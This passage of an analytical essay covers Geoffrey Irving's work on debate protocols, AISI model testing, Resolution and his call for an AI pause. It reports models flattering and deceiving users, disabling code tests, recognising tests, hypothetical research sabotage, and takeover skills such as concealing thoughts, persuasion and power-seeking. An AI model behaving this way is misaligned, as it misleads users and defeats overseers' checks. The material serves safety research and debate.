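Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, was designed to recover the short debates. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability for each one instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a subclaim where his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she gets the direction right and loses in proportion to it if she doesn't. The debate then moves to the subclaim she chose, and a human judgement settles the last round.

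In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that he doesn't know which. He then gives each range a 90 per cent chance of being clear, but no chance that all ten are clear. Suppose the next step were the final check. If Alice picks a range blindly and says that Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero. Since Alice can't find the factor either, she can't benefit from having hidden it.

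But Bob can now use the same trick against an honest Alice. If the number is prime, he can insist that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but only 0.1 wrong about each range. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes in each round by a factor $\rho$, which measures how thinly Bob can spread his doubt across the subclaims. Formally, an argument is $\rho$-stable if the conclusion has at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing whenever each subclaim has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong. For example, $\rho$ is 10 for a chain of ten necessary steps, and 4 for a conclusion supported by two-thirds of the studies of a drug, however many studies there are.

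Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with $d$ levels of subclaims. If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and has a $\rho$-stable argument, her expected payoff is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. And for every strategy Alice might use, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is right}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

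where $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as Bob does more computing. So if Alice earns close to the honest payoff, she must be giving the right answer nearly all the time. Stability matters only for the first result. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim along with the false ones, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The theorem describes Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but the bound on his effort contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, this factor is more than a billion. The bound also grows as $1/\eta^2$, and $\eta$ has to be well below the honest payoff, which is only 1/256 when $\rho = 4$ and there are three levels. The proof remains valid because it treats $q$ as a fixed constant. But the protocol saves work over writing everything out only when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$, so it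 suits arguments with plenty of redundant evidence better than mathematical proofs, where every step matters.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. Two larger claims remain unproved. One is that the questions people care about have stable arguments that an AI can find. The other is that ordinary training would lead the two systems to the strategies in the theorem.

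Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes said the technical work impressed her, but she thought it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading. Her assessment seems right, because the protocol stops a liar from benefiting from obfuscation but cannot distinguish a true argument from a false one when both are unstable. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, but its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

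### From theorem to safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), with Irving as last author, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

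The proofs address only part of the second claim. The first requires a guarantee that the agent explored enough strategies in training, since training cannot reward behaviour the agent never tries. The third relies on continuing to train the agent after deployment. The fourth excludes any use in which a single lie could be catastrophic. Buhl and her co-authors present these as open research problems and did not build or test such a system.

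### Recent experiments with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, did try to train one. They had two copies of a small language model, with one billion parameters, play prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Over as many as 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

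Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and what training by trial and error can learn, not merely to scale. Their evidence doesn't establish that. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator often answered close to 50 per cent even when it was given the passage. These models could not play the game at all, so they are a poor test of what happens when models play it well. Guan and Hou also say the debates were too shallow to test obfuscation. The experiment does show that correct incentives are not enough to get learning started.

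Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested debate on a more realistic task in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. They found that it gave "little to no benefit" over a judge working alone when a language model had to notice deliberate sabotage in AI safety research. Sending many agents to look for different possible sabotages scored somewhat higher than the lone judge, but the difference was within the noise.

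*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) returns to the 2018 worry about judges. It keeps the evidence and conclusion in a debater's turn fixed while varying the style of argument that connects them. The paper concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In August 2026 Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They spoke for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference, and gustaf (2026) published the exchange in *Transcript*. They began by naming beliefs they expected each other to reject, and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. When Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was "beyond the reach of current human institutions", Irving signalled strong disagreement.

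Yudkowsky's most direct challenge to debate is an argument he made in 2002, before the method existed, that a sufficiently capable AI could talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone. A debater with that ability could win without being right. Irving and colleagues answered in 2018 that one short sentence is unlikely to be enough to manipulate someone. If statements are short, manipulation takes several of them, and the opponent can win by exposing the attempt. They acknowledged that training might be safe only because both systems happen to stay honest throughout, in which case nothing would correct a sudden, successful defection.

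*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, sets out his broader case. It argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that AI will not pause at human level. For the second point it cites Go, where programs went from never beating the best players to never losing to them within a year. If the first point is right, a reliable judge may not be enough, because a system could learn to win debates honestly and still pursue other goals. Replying to a similar objection in forum comments, Irving argued that sufficiently strong systems trained to increase a reward will in effect try to increase it, so it is worth writing down "a less hackable reward function".

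Irving's best argument also comes from Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is good, but can watch a second copy of the program respond and see the score when the game ends. The players can become arbitrarily strong without the novice having to improve. But the rules of Go determine the score exactly, whereas a human judge can be misled. None of the proofs rules this out, because each assumes that the answers people give at the last step are good enough.

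## The UK AI Security Institute, Resolution and the case for a pause

When Irving left DeepMind at the end of 2023, he thought AI was advancing faster than the methods for making it safe. The following year, he wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that every technical approach still had to reach important milestones before anyone could rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of the gaps for years. He was hopeful that good solutions would come with enough time, but market pressure kept pushing AI companies to put speed ahead of caution.

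He therefore took a government job to inform governments about the risks and make it easier for society to coordinate on reducing them. Very few senior researchers did technical work close to policy, so he expected to make more difference there than on another company's safety team. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. His other reason was personal. Safety research inside an AI company helps to speed up AI as well as make it safer, and although Irving thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often right, he found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

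He started at AISI in April 2024 as research director. Most of the technical staff were then testing models, while he worked mainly on safety cases for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The introduction to his essay calls him chief scientist but uses the institute's old name, which suggests he had the new title before the institute was renamed in February 2025.

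### What AISI tests

By the time of Irving's March 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, AISI employed about 250 people, nearly 100 of them on technical teams. It concentrates on three catastrophic risks: biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control. Other teams study effects on society, such as how persuasive models are and how much people rely on them emotionally. AI companies cooperate voluntarily and often let AISI test models before release.

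In the quickest tests, a model works alone on a task in a sealed-off computing environment, though a long task can still take days. In slower tests, a person questions the model to gauge how much it knows about a dangerous subject. In the slowest tests, the model helps someone carry out experiments in a biology laboratory. These take too long to finish before a release, so AISI runs them separately and uses the results to judge how far it can trust the quick tests.

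AISI had by then tested more than 30 models, Irving recalled, and its specialists had eventually got past the safeguards every time they tried, though this was taking longer. The skills models would need to copy themselves between machines lagged behind their skills in software engineering and cyberattacks, but were also improving.

AISI reported in 2025 that models could look at a photograph of a laboratory set-up and give troubleshooting advice at the level of someone with a PhD. Newer models are far better at this than older ones, and Irving credits reinforcement learning, even though no program can check the advice. This bears on how far progress can go, because many people think reinforcement learning improves models only on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Irving believes that companies also train models against the models' own critiques, but this is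 an informed guess, since he was not working at an AI company in those years.

A model that completes a dangerous task clearly has the ability, but a failure may be due to a fault in the testing software, too little time or a poor choice of tools. AISI compared models running in basic software with models running in its best general-purpose software, and found that the better software let them reach each level of ability only a few months earlier. That suggests most of the progress comes from the models themselves, but Irving put little weight on the comparison. Finding a model's limit also takes longer as models improve, because a stronger model keeps producing better results the longer it works, much as a Go professional gets more out of an hour's thought than an amateur does.

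### Reward hacking and models that notice tests

Testing how a model will behave is harder than testing what it can do, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Newer models recognise tests more often than older ones. AISI tries to make its tests resemble real work. Its staff watch models while AISI's engineers use them for coding, or change one detail of such a session to give the model a chance to misbehave. Irving was unsure whether these remedies would work.

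In the preceding 18 months, models had flattered users, deceived them and disabled the tests that check their code. Nathan Labenz, the interviewer, suggested that each generation of models brought a new kind of bad behaviour. Irving thought these behaviours were all versions of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how people measure success. People like to receive compliments and to hear that a task went well, so training on their judgements rewards flattery and false reports.

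Irving concluded that separate safeguards could fail together. Companies train away the bad behaviour they catch, leaving the behaviour their methods miss. If three safeguards each stopped nine out of ten dangerous actions and failed independently, one action in a thousand would get through, but if all three missed the same actions, one in ten would. He doubted that the current plan for preventing loss of control could offer much more than 99 per cent reliability.

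The mechanism is plausible, but he gave no measurement of how closely such failures are linked. He also thought people who are sure that ordinary methods will fail are overconfident, because nobody yet has a theory that can predict whether good behaviour will last.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to develop such theory. Irving wanted to bring in specialists in complexity theory, learning theory, game theory and cognitive science, because few of them had applied their knowledge to alignment. As he described it, they would make simplifying assumptions about how models learn and work out which kinds of training method, if any, can succeed. AI companies would still have to adjust any promising method by experiment.

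Some questions have barely been studied. Irving wanted to know, for example, how a model's behaviour drifts when it runs for a very long time, and whether it tends to return to normal after going wrong. He estimated that only a few person-years of work had gone into this so far. The fund was £30 million, according to Resolution's June 2026 launch post.

### From AISI to Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving AISI. He told 80,000 Hours that he was leaving because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area were the two places where he could do his work. He still thought many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments, because one more researcher adds less to a large team than to a small one.

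In June he launched Sequent with colleagues from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured university post for that work. Two weeks later the founders renamed the organisation Resolution, explaining that a friend's start-up had launched as Sequent a month before they did. The new name refers to an algorithm for finding proofs and to a technique in geometry for removing singular points.

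Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, then granted the organisation $160 million. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Resolution says the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, and that it has no other funder yet. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as the funder's largest ever for AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster because AI may transform the world within a few years and organisations need time to hire.

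Resolution argues that finding and correcting faults in current models, as AI companies do, gives no principled reason to expect that a superintelligence will behave well. It wants such a reason before anyone trains a superintelligence. Its founders think a complete proof of safety is out of reach, so they aim to prove theorems under stated assumptions and to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

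The initial research areas are learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, philosophy, agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed reasoning) and personas (the characters a language model can adopt). The founders know of no approach likely to succeed alone, but they hope progress in one area will fill gaps in another. For example, learning theory might predict when training will reach the strategies that the proofs about debate assume.

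The founders could have joined an AI company, where they would have had access to its models and seen how it trains them. They stayed independent partly to avoid being drawn into the same urgent, mostly experimental work as everyone else. They also wrote that "we might need to yell", since they can speak more loudly from outside if they find only obstacles to alignment. But companies may refuse to share their strongest models with an organisation that lacks serious security, or may not be free to share them at all.

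Much of the money will pay for AI systems to do research. Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments, because a computer can check a proof. But the computer can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions, so someone still has to judge whether those definitions describe real AI training.

The founders concede that models do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers, and that some mistakes are very hard to catch when research depends on such judgement. They cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of these worries. They are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if the AI systems are not scheming against them. They also admit that they may take experienced researchers away from other new organisations and will offer few openings to beginners.

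In March, Irving had said that the AI companies' plan to control models for long enough to automate safety research has "various flaws". Resolution also relies on automation, but its version is better protected against errors because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs and an experiment can expose a theorem that has no bearing on real models. Some errors could still pass both checks, and the founders say that finding ways to correct errors is a hard research problem.

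### A 50 per cent chance

As a civil servant, Irving declined to put a number on the risk. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in TIME on 3 October 2026, he put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and wrote that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome (Irving, 2026). He uses the figure, which he does not claim is precise, to convey that several basic debates about AI are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course.

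A summary of the essay, *Media Monitor* (2026), lists four kinds of skill that he thinks would be enough for an AI system to kill everyone:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them;
- persuasion, to get people to act on its behalf;
- concealing its thoughts from people;
- planning and coordination between AI agents.

He considers these very close to skills that companies train for on purpose.

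What he reported from AISI partly supports this. Newer models were more persuasive than older ones, and Irving thought a takeover would need persuasion because too little of the world is connected for hacking alone to be enough. The models were worse at moving between machines. His former DeepMind colleague Rohin Shah has argued that companies will train models on tasks lasting a week or perhaps a month, which is too short for a model to learn that taking over the world is worthwhile. Irving told 80,000 Hours in response that a plan lasting years can consist of tasks that each take less than a week, so a model that can write the plan and do each task could carry out the whole plan.

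An AI system with these skills would also need a reason to use them. Irving expects a misaligned system to seek power and protect itself, because both help with almost any long-term goal. He sees no reason why a model that cheats in small ways would start behaving well once it could do something far worse. But he also said it was unclear whether a model would choose to cause a disaster, and this step in the argument has the least evidence.

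*Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That figure is a minimum for one decade, while Irving's has no time limit, so the two may be closer than they look. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. That danger is real, and most of AISI's work on biological weapons concerns it, but it doesn't make AI less likely to cause extinction.

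Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. This fits Irving poorly, since he wants the industry to stop, although Resolution does raise money by citing the danger. Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* reports a more practical objection from security experts, who think the incidents on record call for tighter oversight, not panic. They may well be right about those incidents, but Irving is worried about systems whose work people can no longer check, and no incident so far has involved such a system.

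A more serious objection, made by the newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2024, is that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy at all. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, disagrees with the newsletter about the danger but has some sympathy with its argument. Scientists accept only evidence strong enough to convince people who start from different assumptions. This makes science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, some eighty years before scientists broadly agreed. But it also gives people who disagree a way to settle on some facts.

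Irving concedes part of this when he explains his figure. A government cannot use a number that mainly expresses unresolved disagreement to judge whether the risk is nearer to 5 per cent or 95. His argument for acting now depends more on the claims that researchers will not settle the disagreements in time and that a pause would reduce the danger.

### The call for a pause

In the TIME essay, Irving called for a pause in AI development now. He had told 80,000 Hours in June that a careful analysis would probably show that the right time to pause had already passed. He would like governments to start with defences that each can build alone, such as those against biological attacks and cyberattacks. They could then arrange a pause of at least a few months when a company is close to training a very dangerous model and, if possible, agree on a longer slowdown by treaty.

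Irving argues that even a short pause could help, because a training method that produces an aligned model might be two to ten times slower than one that doesn't, and a company in a close race could hardly use it without falling behind. He doesn't expect a pause to stop progress completely, and he thinks superintelligence may arrive fairly soon even with a slowdown. But he believes that fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. A treaty would need audits and inspections, and it would not affect every company equally.

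He is not very worried about the economic cost, because businesses have only begun to learn how to use the models they already have. He thinks that if companies trained no new models for ten years, people would still be finding better uses for the old ones. When his interviewer asked for evidence, he cited the wide use of coding systems and his own experience.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long collapse in investment. On this account, progress depends on cheaper computing in the long run and on investment in the short run. Investment has momentum, and once investors take fright it would be hard to restart. Humanity might then never build superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than "even a moderate existential risk".

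If existing models are as valuable as Irving thinks, companies would keep earning money from them during a pause, and investors would have a reason to stay. Computing would also keep getting cheaper, so an AI winter would be more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it. But the size of the risk estimate does matter to the argument, because someone who puts the risk at a few per cent might reasonably accept it for the potential benefits of superintelligence, while a risk of one in two is much harder to justify.

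Irving has no settled view on whether to restrict research, computer chips or the release of models, but says that all of these restrictions would probably help. Christiano, his co-author on debate, has a narrower proposal. He argued in an interview with Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he said, China could steal a superintelligence still in development, and the companies could no longer slow down, even if they saw their own models going wrong.
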